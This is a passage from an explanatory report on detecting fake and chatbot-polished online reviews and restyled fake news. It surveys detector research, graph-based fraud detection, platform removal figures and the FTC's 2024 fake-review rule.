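The consequences depend on how many honest customers polish their reviews with a chatbot. Suppose that 200 of a site's 10,000 reviews are rewritten fakes, 500 are honest reviews polished by a chatbot, and 9,300 are honest reviews written without one. A detector that caught 97% of the machine-worded reviews and wrongly flagged 3% of the others would flag 958, and only about one in five would be fake. A perfect detector would still flag 500 honest reviews along with the 200 fakes, so better detection of machine wording would barely help.

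Detectors can wrongly flag people who write in a second language, even when they don't use a chatbot. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran seven detectors on 91 essays that foreign applicants wrote for an English test. On average, the detectors labelled 61% of these essays machine-written, but they almost always labelled essays by American schoolchildren human-written. Writers with a limited vocabulary choose common words in common orders, which gives their text a low perplexity. Essays are longer and more formal than reviews, and detectors have changed since the study, so the 61% rate may not apply to review sites.

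The study of rephrased reviews suggests a similar risk. Its classifier counted "highly", "suggest" and "outstanding" as evidence of machine writing and, in one review praising a restaurant's vegetarian dishes, even "The". Customers who learned English from a textbook or who write carefully use these words too. Learners' spelling mistakes would make their reviews look more human, so the net effect is uncertain. According to the study, its explanations keep lightly assisted human reviews from being misclassified, but its data had only two categories, real and rephrased.

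### Is there a limit to detection?

Some researchers think that detectors will eventually fail however well people design them. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues made the argument in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, which first appeared in 2023. Let H(x) be the probability that a person writes the text x, and M(x) the probability that a program does. The total variation distance measures how far the two differ over all possible texts:

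TV = ½ × Σ |M(x) − H(x)|

It runs from 0, when the program writes exactly as people do, to 1, when the two never produce the same text. Sadasivan and colleagues proved that the AUC of any detector, the probability that it ranks a random machine text above a random human one, obeys

AUC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

For the 40-word reviews in the invented example, TV is about 0.25, so no detector could have an AUC above 72%. At a TV of 0.1 the ceiling is 60%, hardly better than guessing. TV shrinks as programs imitate people more closely, and the limit applies to every possible detector. A watermark avoids the problem by deliberately making the program's text differ from human text.

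Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) that total variation (TV) grows with the amount of text. Enough text will therefore separate a program's writing from people's unless the two are exactly alike. By the length calculation, if better models halve the difference per word, a detector needs four times as much text to perform as well as before, but that amount is always finite.

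The reply is correct, but it does not help with a single review of 40 words. A site could require longer reviews, but it would lose customers who have little to say. Otherwise it has to pool several reviews, which is impossible for an account with only one. Ten reviews of 40 words from one account contain as much evidence as one text of 400 words, provided that the same program wrote all ten. If it wrote only five, the separation drops from 2 to 1.

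A site can also pool all the reviews of one business. In the invented example, 400 reviews of 40 words make 16,000 words, and if machines wrote a quarter of the reviews, the average score of the pool would be about three standard deviations above that of purely human reviews. The site would have good evidence that machines wrote some of the reviews, but could not tell which.

Pooling also magnifies any error in the assumption about how people normally write. Suppose a hotel's guests are mostly business travellers who write a little more formally, so that their words score 0.01 higher on average. The difference would be too small to notice in a single 40-word review, but over 16,000 words it amounts to about 2.5 standard deviations, and an honest hotel would look almost as suspicious as the one with a quarter of its reviews written by machine.

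## False news rewritten to sound trustworthy (2019 to 2026)

News stories, like reviews, can be rewritten in another style, so that a false story reads like a respected newspaper or a true one reads like a tabloid. Researchers have tested how this affects detectors more thoroughly for news than for reviews, partly because they have better ground truth for news. Fact-checkers investigate news claims and publish their verdicts, so researchers can know that a story is false without guessing from its wording.

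### Grover

Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, trained a language model called Grover on 120 gigabytes of news articles. Grover could write an article to fit a given headline, date and website, in that website's style. In one test, it used the headline and publication details of each of 100 articles from known propaganda sites to write a new article, then a new headline. Mechanical Turk workers rated the trustworthiness of the human-written propaganda at 2.19 out of 3 on average, and Grover's versions at 2.42.

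The workers judged whether an article read as if it came from a trustworthy source, which is largely a question of style. Grover worked from the headline instead of the full text, so this was closer to text generation than to style transfer.

Zellers and colleagues then adapted Grover to separate its own articles from human-written ones. After training on 5,000 examples of each, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 73% for the best other model. It did far worse on GPT-2's reviews, which it had not trained on. They suggested that platforms scan news articles with such models and have people check the results. But they acknowledged that their detectors relied mainly on patterns in the wording rather than evidence, and that machines write truthful news too.

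### One style for true and false sentences

Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, used that second point to argue against judging truth by style. People may write differently when they lie, but a language model writes the same way whether its sentences are true or false. Style can therefore show that a machine wrote a text, but not that the text is false, because honest writers use machines too. The premise about people is doubtful, since Gröndahl and Asokan found no general trace of lying in style, but the argument about machines does not depend on it.

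The team built two tests. In one, Grover answered questions about CNN articles, and the team attached each answer to its article. They threw out the 29% of answers that made no sense and checked the rest by hand, which gave them both true and false sentences written by Grover. In the other, a program added and removed the word "not" in New York Times articles, which reverses statements but barely changes the style. They trained Grover's detector separately for each task.

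| What the detector had to separate | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Human-written articles from articles with one machine-written sentence added | 95% |
| Answers in the reporters' words from Grover's answers | 83% |
| Grover's true answers from its false ones | 71% |
| Original articles from articles with ten changed negations | 65% |
| Original articles from articles with two changed negations | 53% |

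The 71% somewhat overstates how well the detector works. An answer counted as false if any part of it was false, so false answers tended to be longer, and a classifier that used only length reached 56%. The detector's accuracy on short false answers was 62%.

A volunteer who did the same task as the detector had an F1 score of 0.68, close to the detector's 0.71. A second volunteer, who could look things up, scored 0.84. The size of the gap is uncertain because there was only one person in each condition and about 100 examples. Still, looking things up is an obvious way to detect false news, and Schuster and colleagues recommended more work on fact-checking and on evidence outside the text.

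### Restyling the test articles

Wu, Guo and Hooi (2023), in *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, measured how much fake news detectors depend on style. They used three collections, each half real and half fake: 450 political articles from PolitiFact, 7,916 celebrity stories from GossipCop, and 7,500 mostly political articles from LUN, where satire, hoaxes and propaganda count as fake. They set aside a fifth of each collection for testing and had GPT-3.5 rewrite those articles, the false ones in the style of CNN and the true ones in the style of the National Enquirer, an American tabloid.

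All 13 detectors did worse on the rewritten articles. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for three of them and for SheepDog, the detector that the team designed in response.

| Detector | PolitiFact, original | PolitiFact, restyled | GossipCop, original | GossipCop, restyled | LUN, original | LUN, restyled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on the originals | 87.4 | 76.2 | 74.1 | 71.0 | 82.1 | 52.5 |
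| GPT-3.5, no training | 69.6 | 42.1 | 56.3 | 39.6 | 80.0 | 59.6 |
| Llama 2, no training | 63.2 | 33.2 | 53.5 | 25.8 | 71.0 | 32.6 |
| SheepDog | 88.4 | 81.0 | 75.8 | 74.5 | 93.0 | 85.6 |

The largest drop was 38 points, when Llama 2's score on LUN fell from 71 to 33. Wu and colleagues describe this as a 38% decrease, but the score fell by more than half. A score of 33 is also well below what random guessing would give on a collection that is half fake, so the rewriting reversed many of the model's classifications.

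These figures probably overstate what a forger would gain, because the test also restyled the true stories, and a forger can't control how honest newspapers write. Wu and colleagues repeated the test with the true stories in the style of The Sun, a British tabloid, instead of the National Enquirer, and left the false stories in CNN's style. RoBERTa then scored 68.3 on LUN instead of 52.5. Changing the tabloid thus made a difference of 16 points, more than half of the 30-point fall.

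### Training a detector to ignore style

SheepDog learns from several versions of each article. GPT-3.5 rewrote every training article in sober tones and in sensational ones, and training then minimized the sum of three errors:

total error = detection error + style error + explanation error

The detection error is the usual penalty for a wrong verdict on the original article. The style error measures how far the verdicts on a sober and a sensational version differ from the verdict on the original. If the detector puts the chance that a story is fake at 90% for the original and 40% for the sober version, the style error is large, and training brings the two estimates closer. The explanation error measures how poorly the detector predicts which of four faults, such as bias or a lack of credible sources, GPT-3.5 found in each false story.

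Nearly all of the benefit comes from the rewritten versions. Without them, SheepDog's score on restyled LUN articles fell from 85.6 to 53.3, about the same as ordinary RoBERTa's. Without the explanations, it fell only to 84.8.

The method assumes that rewriting a story does not change how true it is. Wu and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to compare originals with their sober versions, and it classified one as supporting the other's central claim in 86 to 89% of cases. Some sober versions may therefore be mislabeled, and GPT-3.5 had also written the versions it was checking. In one example, photos showed a young woman smoking marijuana, but the sober version made the more cautious claim that she was "allegedly" smoking it.

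SheepDog also does not check facts. It uses only the article's text, so it learns which kinds of story tend to be false. This is better than learning which tone tends to be false, but SheepDog could still miss a new lie on an unfamiliar subject.

Several teams have since tried to make detectors less sensitive to style. Park, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Style Augmentation via Large Language Model for Robust Fake News Detection*, used a language model to devise varied style changes for training, concentrating on those that gave the detector most trouble. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FactGuard*, extract the events in an article so that its style has less influence on the classification. Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026), in *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, changed only the emotional tone of articles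 and found that detectors tended to label neutral articles real and emotional ones fake. Their detector, AdSent, rewrites every article in a neutral tone before classifying it.

*MANTIS* (2026) describes the most recent of these detectors. Its training uses six versions of each article, which vary the writing style, the emotion, and whether the story aims to inform or to attract attention. At each step the detector trains on the original and on whichever version it currently gets most wrong. To test the result, the researchers took the articles that a detector had judged correctly and counted how many it got wrong after at least one of three rewrites. The figures for GossipCop were:

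| Detector | Accuracy on originals | Correct verdicts overturned by rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary training | 74.8% | 17.8% |
| SheepDog | 76.3% | 8.6% |
| AdSent | 79.4% | 12.9% |
| MANTIS | 78.6% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, no training | 60.2% | 9.6% |

A low figure in the last column is good only if accuracy is high. DeepSeek's model looks steadier than AdSent, but it classified only 60% of the original articles correctly. A detector that called every story real would never change its verdict, but it would be right only half the time.

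The gains also depend on the test news being similar to the training news. After training on English celebrity news, MANTIS classified 61% of Chinese news items correctly, where guessing would give 50%.

### Newer models

Tone still affects general-purpose models. Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026), in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, evaluated three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on the test sets from Wu and colleagues. The most damaging rewriting lowered accuracy to between 31% and 41% for every model on every test set. Llama 3's accuracy on LUN, for example, fell from 87% to 37%.

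The models' confidence, the probability they assigned to their answers, hardly changed. On LUN it stayed near 95% while accuracy fell sharply. This is a problem for any system that sends only uncertain cases for a further check, as Kostin and colleagues' review detector does.

Singh and colleagues found that sober rewriting reduced accuracy only slightly, while sensational rewriting cut it to between 58% and 83% of its original level. This fits the difference between the two tabloids. Much of the lost accuracy in these tests seems to come from true stories that sound lurid, and less from false stories that sound respectable. However, the researchers did not count errors on true and false stories separately, and GPT-3.5 wrote all the rewrites, so another model's sensational prose might have a different effect.

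Machine wording can make detectors more or less likely to label a story fake. According to *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models* (2023), detectors tended to label machine-written text fake whether or not it was true, including real news that ChatGPT had paraphrased. Das and Dodge (2025), in *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering*, found that detectors missed false stories more often after a language model had paraphrased them, possibly because paraphrasing shifted the sentiment. Both findings could hold if the direction of the effect depends on the texts a detector was trained on.

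Larger models from late 2025 seem to rely more on content. For *Many Ways to Be Fake* (2026), Wang, Koneru and colleagues built 6,798 false articles from claims that the fact-checking site Snopes had investigated. Google's Gemini 3 Flash detected about 95% of the articles that elaborated on a false claim, and when it was correct, its explanations mostly cited factual inconsistencies and wrong names. But it detected only 61 to 66% of articles that slightly altered true claims, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 detected about half of these. Imitating the style of professional journalism or mixing in true facts made articles harder to detect than adding invented authorities did. Every article in the collection was false, so these figures don't measure how often the models mistake true articles for false ones.

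In *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, Lai (2026) measured how often models label true stories from GossipCop as fake. GPT-5.2 mislabelled 20.9% of the celebrity stories and 12.1% of the hard news. DeepSeek-V3.2 had a similar gap, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash made few errors on either kind. Lai then had 50 of the celebrity stories rewritten in the style of hard news. This should have removed the errors if tone had caused them, but DeepSeek's error rate stayed at 10% and GPT-5.2's rose from 22% to 32%. The sample is small, but something other than tone probably caused these two models' errors.

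### Which remedies carry over to reviews

Lai examined the reasons the models gave for 85 of their false alarms. In 35 cases, a model had treated a claim about someone's private life as impossible to verify. Nearly every review contains such a claim. A reporter can ask a ministry whether it passed a law, but nobody can look up whether a customer enjoyed her soup. A checker that treated unverifiable claims as suspicious would therefore flag honest reviews as well as fake ones.

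A site could check some claims in reviews against a hotel's own records and catch a review that praises a swimming pool the hotel does not have. This would work better against generated reviews than against rewritten ones, whose details come from a real guest. A false news story contains at least one false or misleading claim about the world, but a fake review can be entirely true about the hotel and mislead only by implying that the reviewer was a guest.

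AdSent's remedy of neutralizing sentiment also transfers poorly to reviews, because removing a review's sentiment removes the customer's verdict, whereas a news report can keep all its facts when rewritten neutrally.

If a site had reliable examples of honest and fake reviews, it could train a detector to ignore style by teaching it to give the same verdict on an honest review and its polished version. The detector would then be less likely to flag customers for using a chatbot. But it would also give that verdict if somebody else posted the polished version under another name. Rewriting a news story doesn't change whether it is false, but the same review can be honest or fake depending on who posted it.

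## Judging accounts, purchases and networks instead of words (2019 to 2026)

Many researchers and platforms judge the account that posts a review as well as its text. A seller who wants to raise a product's rating needs accounts to post from, often needs orders to go with the reviews, and needs the reviews to arrive soon enough to matter. A chatbot supplies only the text, but Osborne describes websites that meet the other needs by coordinating paid individuals or bots.

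This activity leaves records, and Amazon says its software analyses data including links to other accounts, sign-in activity and review history. Mukherjee and colleagues had found that account behaviour predicted the decisions of Yelp's filter better than wording did, and improving a fake review's wording would not change how the account behaves.

### How a graph neural network works

Researchers represent a review site as a **graph**, a set of points joined by links. In a simple version, the points are accounts and products, and each review links an account to a product it reviewed. A **graph neural network** assigns every point a list of numbers and repeatedly updates each point's list with information from the points linked to that point.

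Suppose that five accounts each give five stars to the same three little-known products, a lamp, a kettle and a phone case, in one night. All 15 reviews read well. To keep the arithmetic short, give every account a single number: 1 if it posted all its reviews in one night, and 0 if it did not. A 1 proves little, because some honest people sign up, review a few things in one evening and never return. Say that they make up one in ten of the reviewers of popular products. The network then works in three steps:

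1. It passes each account's number along its reviews to the products. The lamp and the phone case each receive five 1s. The kettle also has a review from an honest regular customer, so it receives five 1s and a 0.
2. It averages the numbers at each product. The lamp and the phone case get 1, the kettle gets 0.83, and popular products get 0.1.
3. It passes these averages back along the same reviews and averages them again at each account.

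| Account | Own number | Average from its products |
|---|---|---|
| One of the five | 1 | 0.94 |
| Honest newcomer who reviewed three popular products in one evening | 1 | 0.10 |
| Regular customer who reviewed the kettle and two popular products | 0 | 0.34 |

The newcomer and the five accounts have the same first number, so a detector that examined each account alone would treat them alike, but the second number distinguishes them. The regular customer's second number is higher than usual only because she bought the same kettle.

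A working network uses a longer list of numbers for each point, and each review can add its rating, its time and a numerical summary of its text. One round of updates for a point v is

summary(v) = σ(W × average of h(u) over all points u linked to v)

new h(v) = COMBINE(h(v), summary(v))

h(v) is the list of numbers for v, W is a matrix of weights that the network learns from labelled examples, and σ is a fixed function that lets the network learn more than weighted sums. COMBINE can put the two lists side by side, as the table does.

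Averaging can also hide a group of fake accounts. If each of the five had also reviewed seven popular products, their second number would fall from 0.94 to 0.35, about the same as the regular customer's. Fraud-detection networks are designed to filter out such uninformative links.

Zuo, He and colleagues (2026), in *Let Relations Speak*, measured the difference this makes on 45,954 Yelp reviews, using the filter's decisions as labels. Three general-purpose graph networks had AUCs between 0.57 and 0.74. Five networks designed to detect fraud had AUCs between 0.77 and 0.92, and the team's own system, which adds a language model, also reached 0.92.

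About 3.4 million of the 4 million links in this graph joined reviews that gave the same business the same star rating. Only about 49,000 joined reviews by the same user, but those links gave the highest AUC of any single kind. Their higher score may simply reflect a filter that judges whole accounts.

Other common test sets have weaker labels. *Autonomous Chain-of-Thought Distillation for Graph-Based Fraud Detection* (2026) uses two graphs of Amazon reviews, one for digital music and one for instant video, with labels for whether each review was helpful. An unhelpful review is not necessarily fake, so a high score on these graphs is weak evidence that a method can detect fakes.

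### Spam on a second-hand market

An early large-scale use of these networks was to detect advertisements. On Xianyu, an app for second-hand goods owned by the Chinese company Alibaba, people comment on an item before they buy it, and spammers post comments that draw users into risky deals outside the app. *Spam Review Detection with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Li, Qin and colleagues, 2019) describes GAS, a system built to find these comments. The spam was real, but it was not fake praise from supposed customers.

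GAS uses two graphs. The first links users to items through their comments. It exposed the comment "check my profile photo for surprises", which contains no suspicious keyword, because the same user had posted similar comments. The second links similarly worded comments by different users on different items. It helps detect campaigns that spread their messages over many accounts and misspell the keywords that a text filter looks for.

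The researchers built the graphs from 37 million comments by 9 million users. Human experts had marked about 74,000 comments as spam and 1.7 million as legitimate. Because software would remove the flagged comments, Alibaba required 90% precision, and the team compared how much spam each system caught at that precision.

| System | Recall at 90% precision |
|---|---|
| Hand-designed features, no graph | 50.6% |
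| Text network with user and item features, in use at the time | 54.9% |
| Graph of users and items, one round of updates | 66.9% |
| Graph of users and items, two rounds | 67.0% |
| Both graphs | 71.0% |

Nearly all the benefit of the first graph came from immediate neighbours. If the test comments had the same share of spam as the labelled collection, the full system wrongly flagged about three in every 1,000 legitimate comments.

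Alibaba then ran GAS on Xianyu, where it processed millions of comments and consistently found more spam than the older system at the same precision. Each day the company rebuilt the graph from the previous month's records. Human experts reviewed complaints from users the system had punished. When they upheld a complaint, they withdrew the punishment and used the case as a training example.

### A campaign staged by researchers

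In *Detecting LLM-Generated Spam Reviews by Integrating Language Model Embeddings*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) applied a graph network to machine-written reviews. They define spam as coordinated posting by controlled accounts, whether a person or a machine wrote the text, so they don't count an honest customer who uses a chatbot as a spammer.

No public collection of such campaigns existed, so the team simulated one. They took 86,758 Amazon reviews from 2022 and chose 500 products with below-average ratings. Three free language models each wrote five favourable reviews of every product. To simulate fraudsters taking over existing accounts, the team assigned two generated reviews to each account. They dated every fake within five days of the product's first real review. This produced three collections, one per language model, in which 2.8% of reviews were fake.

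Their detector, FraudSquad, treats each review as a point in a network and starts from a numerical summary of its text. It links two reviews if they have the same author, give the same product the same rating, or concern the same product and date from the same month. Each of the 15 reviews in the example above would be linked to the two others by its author and the four others of its product. FraudSquad learns how much weight to give each link. Liu and colleagues trained it on labels for only 1% of the reviews, or 0.1% for a larger Chinese collection.

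| Test data | Share of spam | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews with simulated campaigns | 2.8% | 89 to 92% | 96 to 99% |
| Chinese question-and-answer site, paid posts by people | 34.2% | 99.9% | 87.7% |
| Yelp hotel reviews, labelled by Yelp's filter | 13.3% | 33.7% | 38.0% |

The researchers flagged the most suspicious 3% of the Amazon reviews, so precision could not have exceeded about 93%. The detector was close to perfect on the simulated campaigns, but Yelp had left in place two thirds of the Yelp reviews that the detector flagged.

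The simulation probably made the task easier than a real campaign would. The same team designed the attack and the detector. The fakes were posted close together and all gave five stars, and the detector's links capture both patterns. All the generated reviews came from one set of instructions. Since the collection had no polished reviews labelled as honest, FraudSquad could score well by recognizing machine wording alone. Its text component was reasonably accurate without the graph, and adding the graph helped most on spam written by people.

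### Looking for evidence at JD.com

Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *JARVIS*, tested a different design on real reviews from JD.com, a large Chinese online shop where several of them work. Like the review detector by Kostin and colleagues, JARVIS looks up similar reviews and has a language model weigh them, but it also looks up who posted them:

1. It finds the 25 most similar reviews from the past 30 days. The similarity score gives equal weight to closeness of meaning and to shared words, and it includes descriptions of customers' photos.
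2. It adds the accounts, devices, internet addresses and products connected with those reviews, and then other reviews connected with them at around the same time.
3. A language model reads this evidence, gives the review a risk score and explains its verdict. Software acts on high-risk cases, and people decide the medium-risk ones.

Combining text similarity with account data suits the detection of rewritten reviews. Two reviews may share unusual details by coincidence, but coincidence is much less likely if their accounts also share a device with ten others that praise the same shop.

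Lu and colleagues compared JARVIS with earlier methods on a collection of 300,000 reviews in 15 product categories.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| FraudSquad | 68.6% | 60.1% |
| Network method of He and colleagues, for finding sellers who buy reviews | 80.3% | 81.5% |
| Gambetti and Han's detector of machine-written reviews | 91.6% | 64.8% |
| GAS | 91.7% | 69.2% |
| JD's existing system | 95.3% | 83.0% |
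| JARVIS | 98.8% | 90.1% |

FraudSquad did worse here than a detector that reads only the text, so adding a graph does not guarantee better results. The comparison favours JARVIS in some respects. The team built it for JD's data, and removing accounts, devices and other connected entities from its evidence hurt its performance more than removing the related reviews. Lu and colleagues do not say how they determined which reviews were deceptive or what share of the reviews were deceptive, and precision would drop on a site where deceptive reviews are rarer than in the test.

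JD also ran JARVIS on its live site in a controlled comparison with its existing system. JARVIS caught 27% more deceptive reviews, with 2.2% higher precision when people checked the results. The checks took 75% less time because JARVIS had already assembled the evidence. The checkers accepted 96.4% of its explanations. JD adds more than 1.5 million reviews a day to the search database but runs the full analysis only when something looks abnormal or a person requests it.

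### Fake profiles aimed at recommenders

Manipulating a recommender system with fake accounts, known as shilling, requires accounts with believable histories. In the Agent4SR attack, a language-model agent invents a customer, writes 10 to 20 reviews of ordinary products to match the customer's tastes, and gives the target product the highest rating. A detector that uses only the text of the reviews finds little evidence of fraud.

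*TH-GNN* (Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur, 2026) presents a graph network that links accounts, reviews and products, attaches a time to every link, and examines the gaps between each account's reviews. The researchers simulated all the attacks by adding fake accounts to four public collections: film ratings, Amazon book reviews, Amazon clothing reviews and Yelp reviews.

Across five kinds of attack, the mean F1 score was 0.870. On Agent4SR it was 0.825, 10.9 points above the best text-only method. With one fake account for every 100 real ones, removing the timing information lowered the score from 0.872 to 0.821, a larger drop than removing the text caused (to 0.839). Filtering out the flagged accounts also repaired most of the damage to recommendations. In the worst attack on the film ratings, a measure of ranking quality fell from 0.224 to 0.170, and filtering restored it to 0.219.

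These scores are hard to believe as reported. For Agent4SR, Swarup and colleagues give a recall of about 83% and a false positive rate of 4.4%, with fake accounts equal to between 0.5% and 5% of the real ones. If 100 of 10,000 accounts were fake, the detector would catch 83 of them and wrongly flag about 436 honest accounts, giving a precision of 16% and an F1 score of about 0.27. With 5% fakes, the F1 score would be about 0.62. For it to reach the reported 0.825, nearly a fifth of the tested accounts would have to be fake.

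The text-only method also scored between 0.71 and 0.80 on the film ratings, which contain no review text, so the 10.9-point lead is weak evidence. The value of timing also depends on the simulation, because the researchers chose when the fake accounts posted. They recommend testing attacks that deliberately avoid these patterns.

### Proof of purchase and its weak point

A site can also require proof of purchase. Expedia did, and the hotel comparison by Mayzlin and colleagues suggests that this kept out many fakes. Amazon also accepts reviews from people who bought the product elsewhere, but marks reviews that match an Amazon order as verified purchases. To meet Expedia's requirement or get Amazon's label, a forger needs an order for each review as well as an account and some text.

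An order does not guarantee an honest opinion, as the refunded purchases that sellers arranged on Facebook show.

**Brushing** produces verified reviews without real customers. A seller, or a broker working for one, places fake orders for the seller's own product. To make the delivery records look normal, the seller often ships a cheap item or an empty box to a stranger, then posts the review from one of its own accounts. Because the seller is also the buyer, it gets most of the price back. If the product costs $20, the site takes 15% and the parcel costs $4 to send, each verified fake review costs $7, plus almost nothing for the text.

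Verification therefore makes fake reviews much more expensive but not impossible. It also gives the marketplace more to examine, since a brusher has to either reuse payment cards, addresses and devices or keep finding new ones. A graph network can treat a shared card as a link, just as it does a shared product.

Google Maps and Yelp usually have no record of the sale, so they rely on other signals. The British consumer group Which? tested Google's checks by signing up with brokers who sell reviews. Google replied that automated systems scan every review before publication and that trained staff audit content. Which? then added another fake business, and fake reviews of it still appeared.

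### What the platforms count

Several platforms publish counts of the reviews they stop. Amazon's *Ensuring Customers Have a Trustworthy Reviews Experience* reports that the company blocked "hundreds of millions" of suspected fakes in 2025. Amazon gave more exact figures for earlier years, more than 200 million in 2022 and more than 275 million in 2024. Trustpilot (2026) reports that it removed 7.8 million fake reviews in 2025, which was more than one in ten of the reviews it received, according to NewsIreland.EU's *Trustpilot removes 7.8 million fake reviews* (2026). Tripadvisor (2025) reports every two years, so its latest figures are for 2024.

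| Platform | Year | Total | What the total counts | Share of reviews received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 2025 | Hundreds of millions | Suspected fakes blocked before publication | Not given |
| Tripadvisor | 2024 | 2.7 million | Reviews judged fraudulent | 8.7% of 31.1 million |
| Trustpilot | 2025 | 7.8 million | Fake reviews removed | More than 10% |
| Yelp | 2025 | About 3.7 million | Reviews "not recommended", including some for low quality | 17% of about 22 million |

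These totals do not show which site has the most fakes. Amazon's figure counts suspected fakes, and nobody can calculate their share without the number of reviews submitted. Yelp's figure includes honest reviews that its software classified as unhelpful, and readers can still find them on a separate page.

Tripadvisor's definition is broad in another way. It linked 360,000 of the reviews it removed to schemes in which businesses reward staff for favourable reviews, and some of those reviews may have come from real, satisfied guests. Praise from owners, employees or others connected with the business made up 54% of the fraud.

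Tripadvisor also removed 214,000 reviews in 2024, about 0.7% of those submitted, because it judged that AI had written them. Its head of trust and safety said that removing them spares readers a "sea of sameness". This argument is about style, so it applies equally to a review by an honest guest who asked a chatbot to improve her English.

The totals also depend on how hard each company looks for fakes. A site that removes five million may have caught all of them or only a tenth. Trustpilot's total rose by 73% in a year, from the 4.5 million that TechInformed reported for 2024, when software made 90% of the removals. The rise could be due to more fakes, better software or a stricter standard.

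### Honest reviewers and outside checks

Strict checks do the most harm to people who leave few records, as Singhal and Pacheco found on Yelp. A first-time reviewer has no history to check. Guests at a hostel share an internet address, and a family may share a tablet, so their separate accounts can look connected. Friends who eat together and post that evening resemble the five accounts in the example, at least until one of them reviews something else. Requiring proof of purchase excludes a diner who paid cash at a restaurant that accepts reviews only through bookings, and a guest whose partner booked the room.

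Even a small error rate affects many people on a large site. If 99% of the 275 million reviews that Amazon blocked in 2024 were fake, the other 2.75 million were honest. At 90%, the precision that Alibaba required on Xianyu, the number would be 27.5 million. Amazon says its investigators look for more evidence when a review is suspicious but the case is unclear. That does not help customers whose honest reviews the software confidently labels as fake.

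Outsiders can check very little of this. Platforms keep their methods secret so that forgers cannot study them, and cannot freely publish data on customers' devices and addresses. Researchers therefore work with public data that lacks some of the best evidence, which may partly explain why JARVIS outperformed methods from outside JD.

Outsiders can test a review site in two ways, and each measures only part of the problem. Undercover purchases like those by Which? show that fakes get through, but not how many honest reviews a site rejects. Counting the reviews that disappear does not show whether fakes get through. *Google Maps businesses lose 1.95% of new reviews in 7 days* (Rijo, 2026) reports a study of 2.7 million posts in which reviews that named staff vanished at 1.01 times the rate of others, although Google had introduced a rule about such reviews in April.

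Google Maps users shared more than a billion reviews in 2025, according to Samantaray (2026) in *New ways we're protecting businesses on Maps*. At the rate Rijo reports, nearly 20 million of them would disappear within a week. This estimate cannot include reviews that Google blocked before publication. Finding out how many were blocked, and whether the missing ones were fake, would take Google's own records of the accounts involved.

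## Rules against fake reviews and the tools that write them (2019 to 2026)

Regulators can demand company records that outside researchers never see, and they can seek penalties. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union all now have rules specifically against fake reviews. These rules depend on whether the reviewer had the experience described, so they don't need to ban machine writing. It has been harder to settle whether the maker of a writing tool is responsible for the fake reviews people produce with it. The FTC decided in 2024 that one company was responsible, then reversed its decision a year later.

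### The American rule

Section 5 of the FTC Act has long forbidden "unfair or deceptive" business practices, but a Supreme Court decision made it harder for the FTC to recover money for consumers. *Federal Trade Commission Announces Final Rule Banning Fake Reviews Testimonials* (2024) explains that the rule lets the agency seek civil penalties against those who knowingly violate it. The five commissioners adopted the rule unanimously in August 2024, and it took effect on 21 October.

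Under the FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024), a business may not write, create or sell reviews that materially misrepresent the reviewer's existence or experience, buy such reviews for its own products, or obtain them from its staff or their close relatives.

These bans cover reviews that misrepresent the reviewer's experience. FTC staff explain that people who say they like a product when they don't have misrepresented only their opinion, so a separate section forbids businesses to pay for reviews that must be positive or negative. A hotel that pays an unhappy guest for praise breaks that section even if the review discloses the payment. The condition can also be implied. In the FTC's view, offering a coupon to customers who describe how much they loved their visit implies that the review must be positive. The guest is not liable, because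 the rule applies to businesses and people who make a business of fake reviews, not to ordinary consumers.

The rule does not mention AI, but the FTC's announcement gave AI-generated fake reviews as an example of reviews by people who do not exist. A customer who uses a chatbot to describe her own experience accurately has not misrepresented anything. The rule bars businesses from the kinds of reviews in the bottom row of the table of authorship and experience at the start of this report, whichever column they are in. The FTC also narrowed its draft, which might have banned virtual influencers (computer-generated characters that advertise products) simply because they do not exist.

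The FTC dropped a proposed ban on moving reviews from one product to a substantially different one because it could not resolve objections to its definition of "substantially different product." This matters little for rewritten reviews, which the rule still covers. A seller who rewords a hotel guest's review and posts it under a new name breaks the rule by falsely presenting the new reviewer as a real person who stayed there.

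### What a business has to know

A business that writes or sells fake reviews breaks the rule regardless of what it knew. A business that buys them, or gets them from its staff, breaks it only if it "knew or should have known" that they were fake. Several trade associations wanted to limit this to actual knowledge, while the advocacy group Consumer Reports wanted no knowledge requirement. The FTC kept its standard, and said that businesses that buy reviews need not investigate every one but must respond to warning signs, such as reviews that arrive too soon after purchase, come in a sudden burst, or describe the wrong product.

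A court can impose penalties only if the business knew, or the circumstances fairly implied that it knew, that its conduct was deceptive or unfair and against the rule. The maximum was $51,744 per violation when the FTC adopted the rule, though courts may set far lower amounts and decide how to count violations. A chatbot could write 200 fake reviews for about two cents at the 2024 prices that Lerman and colleagues list, and if a court counted each review separately, the maximum penalty for them would be about $10.3 million.

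### What the rule asks of review sites

The FTC's rule requires sites to do almost nothing about reviews that other people submit. A site that only hosts reviews is exempt from the bans on buying fakes and on getting them from staff, even if it invites customers to post or averages their star ratings. It has no duty to screen reviews or contact reviewers. Members of the public suggested requiring proof of purchase, and Consumer Reports wanted platforms to take reasonable measures against fakes. The FTC declined both proposals because the rule focused on those responsible for clearly deceptive conduct, but said that platforms still bear significant responsibility for fighting fake reviews.

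The exemption ends when a business uses a review in its advertising. The review then becomes a testimonial, and the business is liable if it should have known that the testimonial was false.

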